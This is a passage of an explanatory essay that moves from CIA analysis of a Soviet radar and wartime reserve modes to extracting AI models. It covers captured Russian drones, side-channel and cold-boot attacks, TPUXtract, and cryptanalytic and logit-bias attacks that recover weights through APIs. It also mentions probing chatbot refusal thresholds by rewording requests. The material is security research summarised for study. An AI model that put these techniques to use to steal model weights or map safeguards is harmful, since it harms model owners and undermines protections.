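Analysts can sometimes work out how a system functions without sending it anything or recording its signals. The CIA's *Studies in Intelligence* (1961) describes how they did this with a Soviet missile-guidance radar. From late 1953, observers noticed unusual herringbone road networks around Moscow. In 1954 an American attaché on a flight to Leningrad saw two large wheels, each like a thin yo-yo, spinning in a pit for five or ten seconds. His companion on the other side of the plane saw a herringbone site at the same moment, and they guessed the wheels and the site were connected. British experts suggested the "Yo-Yo" might be a rock crusher.

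Photographs reached the CIA in August 1955. Each wheel was a pair of triangles with the corners cut off, overlapping like a Star of David. One wheel was vertical and the other tilted at 45 degrees. Analysts assumed that the device guided missiles from the herringbone sites, although nobody had yet seen a missile there. They asked how an object of this shape could guide a missile.

Only the edges of the wheels pointed towards the sky where enemy aircraft would appear, so the antennas were probably in the straight parts of the edges. Each part was about 20 feet long and 8 inches wide. The longer an antenna is in one direction, the narrower its beam in that direction, so each edge would produce a fan-shaped beam about 30 times as wide in one direction as in the other. Six edges would sweep six beams across the sky on every turn. The tilted wheel would measure an aircraft's direction and the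 vertical one its elevation, and both could measure its distance.

Most radars of this type had to point at one target and follow it. The Yo-Yo could track several targets at once while it kept scanning, if it had a memory to connect one sweep with the next. The analysts checked their design against about two dozen technical factors and against what Soviet industry could make. They also considered whether the wheels only lit up a target for a missile that steered itself, but one wheel would have been enough for that. They finished in about three weeks and published a report in October 1955, which many specialists doubted.

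A year later Christian Sorge, a German engineer who had worked in the Soviet Union, returned home and described a guidance system called the B-200. He sketched the same overlapping triangles and confirmed 25 or 30 details of the report. Some officials suspected that the KGB had obtained the report and was feeding it back through him, but he knew too many things that the report didn't contain. His account is strong evidence for the analysis because the analysts had reported their conclusions before he spoke.

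American engineers built a working mock-up and tested it in 1958. It located strong targets to within a twentieth of a degree and 25 yards, and it resisted jamming better than expected. Chaff, a cloud of metal strips that returns false echoes, worked against it if properly used. These tests are weaker evidence for what observation alone can achieve, because the engineers had also used Sorge's information. Sorge had left the project in 1952, and the CIA did not know what improvements the Soviets had made since then.

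### Electronic probing and wartime reserve modes

PALLADIUM did what the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Electronic Warfare* (2012) calls electronic probing: intentional radiation designed to enter the devices or systems of potential enemies in order to learn their functions and operational capabilities. Its 2020 replacement, *Joint Electromagnetic Spectrum Operations*, renames this "electromagnetic probing" and refers to "an adversary" instead of potential enemies. The RB-47's sudden descent had the same purpose but would not strictly count as probing, because the aircraft was not sending a signal into the radar.

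Both publications also define wartime reserve modes as characteristics and operating procedures of sensors, communications, weapons and other equipment that will help in war if opposing commanders do not know or understand them beforehand. Opposing commanders who knew about them in advance could exploit or neutralise them. A radar might, for example, have a set of frequencies that its crew never uses in peacetime. The 2012 publication adds that forces hold such modes back for war or emergencies and that they are "seldom, if ever, applied or intercepted" before then. Neither a listening aircraft nor a PALLADIUM team can measure a mode that is switched off, so an opponent who has carefully measured the radar's normal behaviour may still be unprepared for how it behaves in war.

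Keeping a mode secret by never using it also means that the owner learns less about it. Engineers can test it in a shielded room or over cables, but they may miss faults that appear only in the field. According to the CIA article on power measurement, the ground and surroundings at a site can significantly change an antenna's beam compared with the test range. Crews can practise on simulators, but they can't find out how the mode works against real aircraft and jamming. If they practise in the open, someone may record the signal.

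Even a careful test can give off signals that an adversary can detect. Another article in the same issue describes a newer version of the SA-2 missile, which the Soviets rarely fired. About every six months, a test crew connected each missile to its equipment by cable and checked its electronics, including the fuze that sets off the warhead near an aircraft. A few thousandths of a watt escaped from the missile's antennas, sometimes for only seconds. American engineers designed an unattended receiver to wait for these signals and calculated that it could pick them up from 12 miles away. A reserve mode that needs regular checks has the same weakness, though the fuze was not necessarily a reserve mode itself.

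Capture can also end the secrecy. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine for Electronic Warfare* (2000) notes that exploiting an adversary's equipment can verify its wartime reserve modes. Once a force uses a reserve mode in battle, the enemy can record it and start to adapt. The owner therefore has to choose between testing a mode enough to rely on it and hiding it well enough to surprise an enemy. AI developers face a similar choice when they withhold a model or capability from release.

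### How far the comparison with an AI model goes

Probing a radar resembles querying an AI model. In both cases, an outsider chooses the inputs and watches the responses to find a threshold that the system's owner has not disclosed. The PALLADIUM team did this by changing the size of a false aircraft, much as someone might reword a request in small steps until a chatbot refuses. The cause of a response can also be unclear in both cases. A refusal may come from the model or from a separate filter, just as a missed target may be the fault of the receiver or the operator.

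The comparison fails because an adversary can query a hosted model far more often, and with far less effort, than a radar. The Havana operation needed a destroyer, a submarine and a team of linguists to make a handful of observations, and it was nearly fired on. A customer of a hosted model can automate thousands of queries and receive each answer directly, without intercepting it. This makes it practical to map many thresholds in a model, whereas PALLADIUM could measure only a few in a radar.

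The comparison with radar also fails on copying. A report that operators have seen a false aircraft reveals one fact about the radar's sensitivity, and no number of such reports would show an engineer how to build the receiver. To copy an AI model, a developer can train a student model on its replies.

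## Captured machines that carry an AI model

An adversary who recovers a drone that runs its own AI model may find the model's weights on board. More drones now carry such models, mainly because jamming has made it risky to rely on a radio link to a pilot or a distant computer.

### Why jamming moves the model on board

Pilots steer most of Ukraine's small attack drones by radio while they watch video from the drone's camera. Jammers drown out these signals with stronger ones on the same frequencies. Kateryna Bondar interviewed dozens of officials and manufacturers for CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. She describes Russian jammers that disrupt signals within 200 to 300 metres of a valuable target, so a pilot can lose control just before impact.

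A computer on the drone can guide it when jamming cuts the pilot's control link. The pilot picks a target while the drone is still outside the jammer's range, and the software then follows the target in the camera image and steers the drone the rest of the way. Bondar's interviewees estimated that 10–20% of strikes succeed without this guidance and 70–80% succeed with it. The interviewees use or sell these systems, so the real gain may be smaller.

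A drone can't send its images to a larger model when its radio link is jammed, so it has to carry the model's weights on a chip cheap enough to lose. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, makes a module with a camera and a small computer that costs about $50 to $100.

A captured machine contains little of its AI model when the model runs in a ground station or on a server. Kronshtadt, the Russian maker of the Orion reconnaissance drone, claims to use AI to help operators at their workstations. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, Ukrainian specialists who examined downed Orions did not find the kind of advanced computer that onboard AI usually needs. The wrecks cannot show how well the workstation software works or whether Kronshtadt has put it into service.

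### What examiners have found in Ukraine

The V2U, a small Russian attack drone, is the best-documented case. It first appeared in combat in February 2025, and Defence Intelligence of Ukraine published details of its parts on 9 June. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) lists a camera, a downward-facing laser sensor, a 128-gigabyte drive and an Nvidia Jetson Orin module on a Chinese circuit board. The intelligence agency thought the drone navigated by comparing the camera's view with terrain images on the drive. It also reported that the V2U could search for and select targets by itself.

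The V2U drones that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 had mobile-phone modems, so an operator could have steered them remotely. CSIS reports that the ones intercepted in October and November had no modem or other outside link. The lack of a link is better evidence of autonomy than the Nvidia module is.

The table adds three later or less well-documented finds. The Shahed entry comes from CRINK Alliance Project's *Russia Benefitting in Ukraine War From AI Collaboration With U.S. Adversaries* (2025), a US Army paper. Some details of the Molniya, the type of drone that struck the Zaporizhzhia petrol station, come from BlackSeaNews' *Мини-компьютер Nvidia обнаружили в самонаводящихся российских дронах* (2026), a Russian-language summary of the New York Times investigation.

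| Weapon | Who examined or found it | Hardware | Evidence about the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| **V2U** | Defence Intelligence of Ukraine, June 2025, and other Ukrainian specialists later that year | Jetson Orin, camera, laser sensor, 128 GB drive | Analysts studied recovered software and reportedly identified a type of recognition model |
| **Jet-powered Shahed** | Ukrainian drone hunters, June 2025 | An advanced computing platform | The Army paper describes it as AI that can navigate despite jamming |
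| **Molniya** | Ukraine's domestic intelligence service and other specialists, after attacks from May to July 2026 | Jetson Orin | Specialists read the code and report that petrol stations were among its targets |
| **S-71 Monochrome missile** | Defence Intelligence of Ukraine, August 2026 | Jetson Orin | None published |

Nvidia's modules have turned up in other Russian weapons. For *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles*, Jackson (2026), a lawyer, searched Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's public database as it stood on 13 November. He found nine Nvidia entries, covering seven kinds of drone and missile, among 6,377 component records.

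None of these accounts reports that anyone has recovered a working model. To show that, an examiner would have to copy the weights, run them on new images and describe what the model recognised. The Molniya case comes closest, because investigators read the drone's unencrypted code. An object-recognition program usually loads its weights from a file on the same device, so they could probably copy the weights too.

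The evidence on the V2U's model is less direct. CSIS reports that the drone runs a trained version of YOLOv5, an open-source program that finds objects in images, but does not report that anyone has extracted or run the model. The study also says the V2U recognises things by contrast, shape and motion rather than by category, which is odd because YOLOv5 is designed to give each object a category. Testing a recovered model would show how it recognises things. Ukraine may have done such a test and kept it secret, since Russia could use published results to decide what to change.

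### How an examiner can get a model out of a device

The easiest method is to copy the model from storage. If the drive or memory chip has survived and is not encrypted, an examiner can connect it to another computer and look for the file, which may be small. A recognition model with 10 million weights, at one byte each, takes up 10 megabytes, less than a ten-thousandth of the V2U's drive.

Developers often convert a model to suit one type of chip. This makes the model harder to retrain, but it will still run on another chip of the same type. Nvidia's Jetson computers are easy to find. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, notes that resale markets supply them even though Nvidia does not sell them in Russia. Damage to the captured machine is often a bigger obstacle. The Jetson parts that Ukrainian officials showed to reporters were damaged but recognisable,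 according to Izvestia Ukraine's *Американські мікрокомп'ютери Nvidia виявлено в уламках збитих російських дронів* (2026).

Encrypting the model file protects it in storage but not in use. An ordinary chip can't calculate with encrypted weights, so it first decrypts them into its working memory. An examiner with a drone that still has power may be able to read them there. Memory chips also keep their contents briefly after the power goes off, and for longer when they are cold, which attackers can exploit in a cold-boot attack.

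An examiner who can't read a machine's storage or memory can still measure side channels, such as timing and electromagnetic emissions, while the chip runs. A chip's circuits draw current as they switch, and the changing current produces an electromagnetic field. Different calculations take different lengths of time and produce different fields, so a recording of the field can partly reveal what the chip was doing. *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (2024), by Péter Horváth and colleagues, combines timing with electromagnetic measurements to distinguish the architectures of image-recognition models.

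### TPUXtract and the difference between structure and weights

In December 2024 a team at North Carolina State University published the most complete recovery of a model's structure by this method. *TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) targeted the Edge TPU, a Google chip that runs models on small devices. The team removed the chip's fan and heat sink, scanned its surface in a 10-by-10 grid with a probe, and left the probe where the signal was strongest. Then they recorded the field while the chip ran a model.

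A neural network works in layers, each of which calculates with the output of earlier ones. The team allowed for 5,528 possible configurations of each layer, which differed in type, size and other settings. It ran every candidate for the first layer on the chip, recorded the emissions and compared them with those of the target model. The measure of similarity was the Pearson correlation,

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²),

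where xᵢ and yᵢ are the strengths of the two signals at moment i, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. If the signals rise and fall in exact proportion, r is 1. The team took the candidate with the highest r as the first layer, kept it in place and tried every candidate for the second.

Identifying the layers one at a time keeps the search manageable. Two layers have about 31 million (5,528²) possible combinations, but the team needed only 2 × 5,528 = 11,056 recordings to identify both. Each layer took about three hours. At that rate, a model with 28 layers takes three and a half days, and the largest in the study, with 242 layers, takes about a month.

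On average the method recovered 99.91% of the settings in 18 models, and it made no mistakes in 14 of them. In one model with 308 settings, the method made only one error, reading a layer with 965 nodes as having 963.

These figures describe the model's structure. Kurian and colleagues did not extract the weights, which they list as a limitation. A university press release (Shipman, 2024, *Researchers demonstrate new technique for stealing AI models*) reported that the technique could "recreate a stolen AI model with 99.91% accuracy". That is misleading, because a network with the right structure and the wrong weights gives useless answers. A thief would still have to train the copy or get the weights another way.

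The structure of a drone's model may not be secret. If the V2U does run YOLOv5, anyone can download the design, and the Russian developers' additions are in the weights. The North Carolina method also needs a working chip, so a burnt-out module from a wreck would be no use. The attacker must be able to load other models onto that chip or an identical one.

Other researchers have recovered weights, mostly from simpler devices or only in part. The table is based on Kurian and colleagues' survey of earlier attacks.

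| Year and target | Method | Structure | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2019, simple microcontrollers** | Electromagnetic and timing | Part | Yes, for small networks |
| **2021, Intel Neural Compute Stick 2** | Cold boot | Connections between layers, but not their types | Yes |
| **2023, AMD-Xilinx accelerator** | Electromagnetic | Part | First two layers only |
| **2024, Nvidia Jetson Nano** | Electromagnetic and timing | Yes, if the model is already known | No |
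| **2024, Google Edge TPU** | Electromagnetic | Almost all | No |

In *BarraCUDA*, a 2025 security conference paper, Horváth and the same colleagues also used electromagnetic analysis to recover weights from a Jetson Nano, an older relative of the module in the Russian drones. All of these were laboratory experiments on intact devices, so they show what a well-equipped examiner could do with a drone that landed without damage.

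### Protections and their costs

Bondar's study for CSIS identifies encryption as Ukraine's main defence against copying. It reports that an enemy can copy a drone's hardware within weeks but needs considerably longer to copy encrypted software. The study gives no figure for the delay, and some of its information comes from companies that sell the software.

An attacker who gets the encryption key can read the model's weights. A drone that flies without a radio link can't fetch the key from a server, so it has to carry the key on board. The manufacturer can store the key in a part of the chip that ordinary programs can't read. But the chip still has to decrypt the weights to use them, so an attacker can still attack the working memory and side channels.

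VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian drone guidance system, requires a PIN before each mission. Without the PIN, an enemy who captures the drone can't use its targeting functions, and so can't simply relaunch it. But the PIN doesn't protect the model's weights unless the software also uses it to encrypt them. Even then, a short PIN is easy to find by trial and error if the enemy can copy the encrypted file to another computer.

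An erasable key gives better protection. The crew can load the key just before launch into memory that loses its contents without power, so a crash that disconnects the battery also erases the key. This fails if the battery stays connected, and some drones land almost intact, as a LUCAS apparently did in Iraq. The drone could instead erase the key when it detects a crash, but then a hard launch or a brief loss of power might erase it too early and ruin the mission.

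Tamper detection triggers the same erasure when a switch, a light sensor or a mesh of fine wires detects someone opening the case. It needs power, and it works best against an opponent who has only one specimen. Russia launched about 2,200 Molniya-2 drones in September 2025 alone, according to CSIS, so Ukrainian examiners can spoil several while they learn to open one. The protection also adds weight and cost to a drone whose first version reportedly cost about $300.

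Developers can make side channels harder to read by adding dummy operations, changing the order of calculations or running unrelated tasks at the same time. Kurian and colleagues suggest all three, and *No TPU Left Behind* (2025) looks at how to add side-channel protection to Edge TPUs. Extra operations take time and battery power. Suppose a drone's model analyses each image in 30 milliseconds, fast enough for a camera that takes 30 images a second. If dummy operations add a fifth to that time, the model needs 36 milliseconds and can handle only about 28 images a second, so the drone has to skip some images or use a faster chip.

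A smaller model limits what an opponent can gain from a captured machine. Ukrainian companies already train small models for narrow tasks, mainly because these run on cheap chips and are quick to retrain. A drone that recognises only tanks and artillery reveals nothing about how its owner finds radars or ships. But it will also miss targets it wasn't trained to recognise, and its developers have to maintain more models. However, Bondar reports that a team at Ukraine's defence ministry found several specialised models much more accurate on drone footage than one general model.

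### The law on captured models

The 1907 Hague Regulations allow an army to seize movable state property that can support military operations. Samuel White, a researcher in military law at UNSW Canberra, sees little reason to treat a captured drone's software differently from its hardware, since both are military property (*From War Booty to War Learning*, Lieber Institute, 2026). By his reasoning, a state that may dismantle a captured radar may also extract and reverse-engineer a captured model.

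Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to review whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon. White argues that a captured model may count as a new weapon if its captors substantially retrain it before putting it into service. Any earlier review by the original owner would help little, because the retrained model would have learned from different data and might be part of a different weapon.

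The argument about seizure is fairly secure because it extends a rule that states already apply to other equipment. The argument about review is less settled, and White presents it as a difficult question. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I also covers the acquisition of weapons, so a state that uses a captured model unchanged may have to review it too. If so, it is unclear whether retraining the model would require a second review. Russia and Ukraine are parties to the protocol, but the United States is not.

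White also claims that a model's weights encode thousands or even millions of operational decisions, and that capturing them is therefore like acquiring an institution's experience. The war in Ukraine offers some support for this. According to Long War Journal, Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian expert who has inspected recovered V2Us, said in May 2025 that Russia was launching 30 to 50 of them a day and training their AI in the process. A model trained on footage from those flights would reflect conditions that are expensive to reproduce.

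But a recognition model is trained mostly on labelled images, many of which may be public. ZIR System, a Ukrainian company, trained its target-recognition software on open-source data. Much of an army's experience also goes into plans that never become part of a model. An operator of Ukraine's Lyutyi long-range drone told CSIS that analysts prepare a 15-to-20-page document for each mission, with details of the target and its air defences. Capturing the drone's recognition model would not reveal how the analysts chose the route.

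A captured Russian model has learned to find Ukrainian targets. Ukraine could study it to see which disguises work, but would have to retrain it to attack Russian equipment, except for the Soviet-designed types that both armies use. A model can also go out of date. In 2022 the team at Ukraine's defence ministry trained models on footage from roadside cameras to track Russian columns. Those models became much less useful when Russian forces withdrew from northern Ukraine and the fighting moved.

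White acknowledges that a captured machine may hold only a fraction of the capability behind it, and that a seized server could hold many models. The claim about experience fits servers better, especially if they also store the training images. Kronshtadt offers a system, Mushtra-E, that retrains recognition models on footage from the user's own drones, and it has a version for units in the field. An opponent that captured a Mushtra-E system with its data would get the images, the labels and the means to keep training.

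## Calculating a model's parameters from its answers

An adversary who can only query a model may still be able to calculate its weights. The model computes each answer by applying a formula to an input the adversary chose. If the adversary knows the form of the formula, each answer gives an equation in which the weights are the unknowns, and enough equations determine them.

### Solving equations

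Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed how easy this is for logistic regression, a simple model that estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. The model multiplies each of its d inputs by a weight, adds the results to a constant called the intercept, and converts the sum to a probability:

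p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b))).

An attacker who receives p can reverse the conversion by calculating the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which equal the weighted sum. There are d weights and one intercept to find, so d + 1 well-chosen queries are enough. With two inputs, the attacker needs three:

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Probability returned | Log-odds | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 62.2% | 0.5 | b = 0.5 |
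| (1, 0) | 92.4% | 2.5 | w₁ + b = 2.5 |
| (0, 1) | 37.8% | −0.5 | w₂ + b = −0.5 |

The intercept is 0.5 and the weights are 2 and −1. The attacker can now calculate the model's output for any input without paying for another query. For example, the model would return 81.8% for the input (1, 1).

Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average, and 113 at most, to extract models of this kind, which would have cost less than ten cents at Google's prices. They also extracted models they had trained in their own accounts on Amazon's live service. One that recognised handwritten digits took 650 queries and 70 seconds. The number of queries depends on how many weights the model has, not on how much data its owner collected, so a model trained on a million records takes no more queries to extract than one of the same size trained on a thousand.

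The same researchers extracted a small neural network with 2,225 unknown parameters. Its equations can't be solved directly, so they used a search that adjusts the copy's parameters until its answers fit the original's. With five queries per parameter, the copy chose the same category as the original for more than 99.9% of test inputs. But this kind of search can find parameters that fit the answers well yet differ from the original's.

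### Finding where a unit switches on

Cryptographers developed a more exact method for networks that use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Each unit calculates a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive (the unit is on) or zero otherwise (the unit is off). While no unit switches on or off, the network is a linear function of its input, so its output changes at a constant rate, or slope, as the attacker moves the input along a straight line. When a unit switches, the slope changes abruptly. The attacker can find this critical point by repeatedly halving an interval and comparing the slopes at its two ends.

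Suppose one unit in a network with two inputs computes max(2x₁ − x₂ − 1, 0), and the network multiplies the result by 3 and adds it to the output. The attacker finds a critical point at (1, 1) and measures the slopes on either side of it:

| | Slope in x₁ | Slope in x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| **Unit off** | 1 | 4 |
| **Unit on** | 7 | 1 |
| **Difference** | 6 | −3 |

The other units contribute the same amount on both sides, so they cancel out. This leaves the unit's own weights, 2 and −1, multiplied by 3. The weighted sum must be zero at (1, 1), so the intercept is −3. The attacker has recovered 6x₁ − 3x₂ − 3, which is three times the true formula. The extra factor doesn't affect the copy's answers, because the copy can multiply this unit's output by 1 instead of 3.

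The sign is a bigger problem because the attacker can see that a unit switched at (1, 1) but not on which side of the boundary it is active. If the attacker guesses wrong, the copied unit will be active wherever the real one is inactive.

After recovering every unit in the first layer, the attacker can calculate that layer's output and attack the second layer in the same way. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, did this for networks with up to three hidden layers (the layers between the input and the output). They compared the problem to recovering a cipher's secret key by encrypting chosen messages, and noted that cipher designers spend years preventing this while neural network designers don't try to. Their largest network had about 100,000 parameters, and the copy's output never differed from the original's by more than about 0.00000003.

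They had to know the network's architecture and be able to send it any numbers they liked and receive its exact output, calculated with 64-bit precision. In general, they also had to find the signs by trying every combination. A layer with 10 units has 1,024 combinations, but one with 256 units has 2²⁵⁶, far more than any computer could try.

### Deeper networks and answers without scores

Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, recovered the signs one unit at a time. They started at a critical point and nudged the input in a direction that affects one unit much more than the others. The nudge changes the output more if the unit is on than if it is off. A single measurement can give the wrong sign, so they repeated it at 200 points for each unit. The method's running time grows as a fixed power of the network's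 size (polynomial time), instead of doubling with each added unit (exponential time). They found all the signs in a network with eight layers of 256 units in 32 minutes on a 256-core computer.

That experiment assumed that the attacker already knew the weights except for their signs. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) explain in *Navigating the Deep* that earlier attacks could not get those weights beyond the third layer. The attacks sometimes treated a critical point in a deeper layer as one in the layer under attack, and sometimes had too few independent equations. After fixing both problems, Liu and colleagues carried out a complete attack on networks with eight layers of eight units. They recovered more than 99% of the weights that could affect the output, but for about a quarter of inputs the output depended on at least one weight they had not recovered. When they doubled the width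 to 16 units, the attack stopped at the seventh layer.

Many services return only a label, such as "dog" or "car", so an attacker can't measure slopes. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) presented the first attack for this case. It worked on a network with 100,000 parameters. According to *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024), though, none of the networks it was tested on had more than four hidden units, so nearly all the parameters must have been connections from the inputs.

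Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues used the boundary between labels instead. An attacker can find an input at which "dog" turns into "car" and then follow the boundary from there. The boundary bends only where a unit switches, so each bend is a critical point that the attacker can find without seeing any scores.

They tested the method on a network with 935,370 parameters but did not carry out the complete attack. For each layer, they assumed they had already recovered the previous layers perfectly. They also calculated some slopes from the network's own weights and left out a sorting step that would have taken weeks. The network was also too inaccurate to be worth stealing, since it classified 52% of its test images correctly when the best models managed 99.5%.

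In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) found a further difficulty, which is that some units in trained networks are almost always on. These units cause hardly any bends, yet their weights affect every later layer, and the number of queries needed to see one switch off grows exponentially with depth. To get around this, the researchers work out the missing weights from the bends that units in the next layer cause.

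In September 2026 the same three researchers completed what they believe is the first label-only attack on trained, deep networks that uses no inside information. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, report that their copies agreed with the originals on 98.5% to 100% of inputs. These inputs were random noise, so the figures describe how well the weights match rather than how well the copies read pictures of digits.

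| Attack | What the attacker sees | Network | Queries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Carlini and colleagues, 2020** | Exact output | 1 layer of 128 units, 100,480 parameters | 3 million | Complete |
| **Canales-Martínez and colleagues, 2023** | Exact output | 8 layers of 256 units, 1.2 million parameters | No complete attack | Signs only |
| **Liu and colleagues, 2025** | Exact output | 8 layers of 8 units, about 25,000 parameters | 930 million | Nearly complete |
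| **Carlini and colleagues, 2024** | Label only | 4 layers, 832 units, 935,370 parameters | No complete attack | Each layer separately |
| **Ito and colleagues, 2026** | Label only | 4 layers of 16 units, about 14,000 parameters | 5.3 billion | All units except those almost always off |
| **Ito and colleagues, 2026** | Label only | 6 layers of 16 units, about 14,000 parameters | 106 billion | All units except those almost always off |

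The complete attacks since 2020 have worked on deeper networks and with less informative answers, but the networks have been smaller and the attacks have needed far more queries. At 1,000 queries a second, 106 billion queries would take more than three years. The target was a classifier of handwritten digits or clothing that anyone could train in minutes from public images. These attacks show that an adversary can calculate a network's weights from labels alone, but would not save money by doing so.

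### The last layer of a language model

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, started from the output end instead. A language model turns a prompt into a list of h numbers, the hidden state, and h is called the model's hidden width. The final layer multiplies this list by a matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and the result is the logits:

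z = W · g(p),

where g(p) is the hidden state for prompt p. The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden width. The open LLaMA models, for example, have 32,000 tokens and widths between 4,096 and 8,192. The model therefore produces 32,000 logits from at most 8,192 independent numbers, and this leaves a pattern that an outsider can find.

In a toy model with four tokens and a hidden width of 2, four prompts might give these logits:

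| | Token A | Token B | Token C | Token D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prompt 1** | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| **Prompt 2** | 1 | 3 | 4 | −2 |
| **Prompt 3** | 3 | −1 | 2 | 4 |
| **Prompt 4** | 4 | 7 | 11 | −3 |

The third row is twice the first minus the second, and the fourth is the first plus twice the second. Two rows are enough to produce the rest, however many prompts the attacker adds. The number of independent rows, called the rank of the matrix, equals the hidden width.

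In every row, C is A plus B, and D is A minus B, so the same must hold for those tokens' weights in the final layer, W. The attacker could write these weights as (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1). But (2, 0), (0, 5), (2, 5) and (2, −5) would give the same logits if the first coordinate of each hidden state were half as large and the second a fifth as large. The attacker therefore recovers W only up to a linear transformation, and the researchers proved that for standard language models, no one can recover it exactly from logits.

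Real logits contain rounding errors, which make every row look slightly independent of the others. The researchers therefore used singular value decomposition, a standard technique that measures how much each independent direction contributes. They looked for the point where the contributions drop sharply to almost zero. In a test on LLaMA 65B, this gave a width within two of the correct value, 8,192. For GPT-2 Small it gave 757 instead of 768, because the model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

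No known commercial service returned all the logits. OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens, and it also let customers add a number, called a logit bias, to the logits of chosen tokens to make certain words more or less likely. An attacker can add a large bias to four tokens, which lifts them into the top five beside the token that would normally come first. Subtracting the bias from the results gives the gap between each of the four tokens' logits and that of the normally first token. At four tokens per query, it takes 25,000 queries to cover a vocabulary of 100,000 for one prompt. An attacker who wants only the model's width needs far fewer tokens.

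With OpenAI's permission, the researchers tried this on five of its models:

| Model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of extracting the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ada** | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| **babbage** | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| **babbage-002** | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| **gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct** | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| **gpt-3.5-turbo-1106** | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

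OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. This confirmation makes the evidence unusually strong, because owners of secret models rarely check outsiders' results.

The final layer is a small part of a model. In LLaMA 65B it has about 262 million weights, or 0.4% of the total. The researchers saw no immediate practical use for the recovered layer, although the width is a clue to a model's overall size. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024), which describes the same weakness, argues that it does more good than harm and suggests that customers could use the pattern in the logits to check whether a provider has changed a model.

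OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive, but they did not remove the underlying leak. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues had already shown that an attacker who can set a bias but sees no probabilities can still recover logits, with about four queries per logit. This works because the smallest bias that makes a token the model's first choice equals the gap between that token's logit and the highest one. In June 2025, *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* noted that OpenAI's API still offered both a logit bias and the log-probability of the most likely token.

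Probabilities show only the differences between logits, but in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, Chen and Gong (2026) recovered the exact logits of a pair of tokens in at most 52 queries. Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, so when a program adds a bias to a logit, the rounding depends on the logit's absolute size. Chen and Gong used this rounding to work out the logits by choosing biases and observing which token the model produced. They also extracted the final layer of a small model, again up to a linear transformation, using only the tokens it produced. Their method still needs an API that accepts a bias.

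### Why a whole language model is still out of reach

No published attack has recovered all the weights of a full-size language model through its API. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover weights from layers before the final one, because the calculations there are not linear. Researchers have since made progress on several obstacles, but only one at a time and in simplified settings.

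The attacks on ReLU networks depend on changing an input by a tiny amount, which is possible with a pixel's brightness but not with a word. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) avoids this problem by taking one component out of a language model and querying it directly with arbitrary numbers. The attack doesn't deal with the earlier layers that produce the component's input in a complete model, or the later layers that transform its output.

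Most language models also use smooth functions in place of the ReLU, so their output has no sudden bends to find. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) uses the curvature of the output instead. Language models also contain attention layers, where the calculation for each token can use the tokens before it. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) proves that an attacker can recover the weights of such layers in a simplified case, and describes the work as having no immediate implications. A later paper, *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026), studies layers that run several attention calculations side by side, as those in real models do.

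Low numerical precision is another obstacle. Most of the attacks need 64-bit calculations, but commercial models typically use 16 bits or fewer, and coarse rounding can hide the small changes in slope that an attacker has to measure. In November 2026, *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* gave this as one reason such attacks would not work on its own 16-bit image models, which are far simpler than a language model.

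Even the final layer is hard to extract through an API that returns only text and accepts no logit bias. If the model samples tokens according to their probabilities, an attacker can estimate those probabilities by sending the same prompt many times and counting how often each token appears. Estimating a probability p with a relative error of r takes about 1/(p r²) samples, so an error of 1% takes ten billion samples for a token with a one-in-a-million chance. Extracting the final layer of a model with a width of 8,192 requires at least 67 million logits, most of them for tokens that the model would almost never choose.

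The main obstacle to calculating a large model's weights is that nobody knows how to choose prompts that reveal them efficiently, or how to calculate them from the replies. The quantity of information is a smaller problem. Each token from a vocabulary of 32,000 carries at most 15 bits, so 65 billion weights of 16 bits each would fit into about 70 billion tokens. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, that would cost $700,000, which a large company or a state could afford. The largest attack by Ito and colleagues, on a network with about 14,000 parameters, used hundreds of thousands of times more queries than the minimum calculated in this way. Most people who copy large models therefore train a student model on the answers instead.

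## Training a copy on a model's outputs

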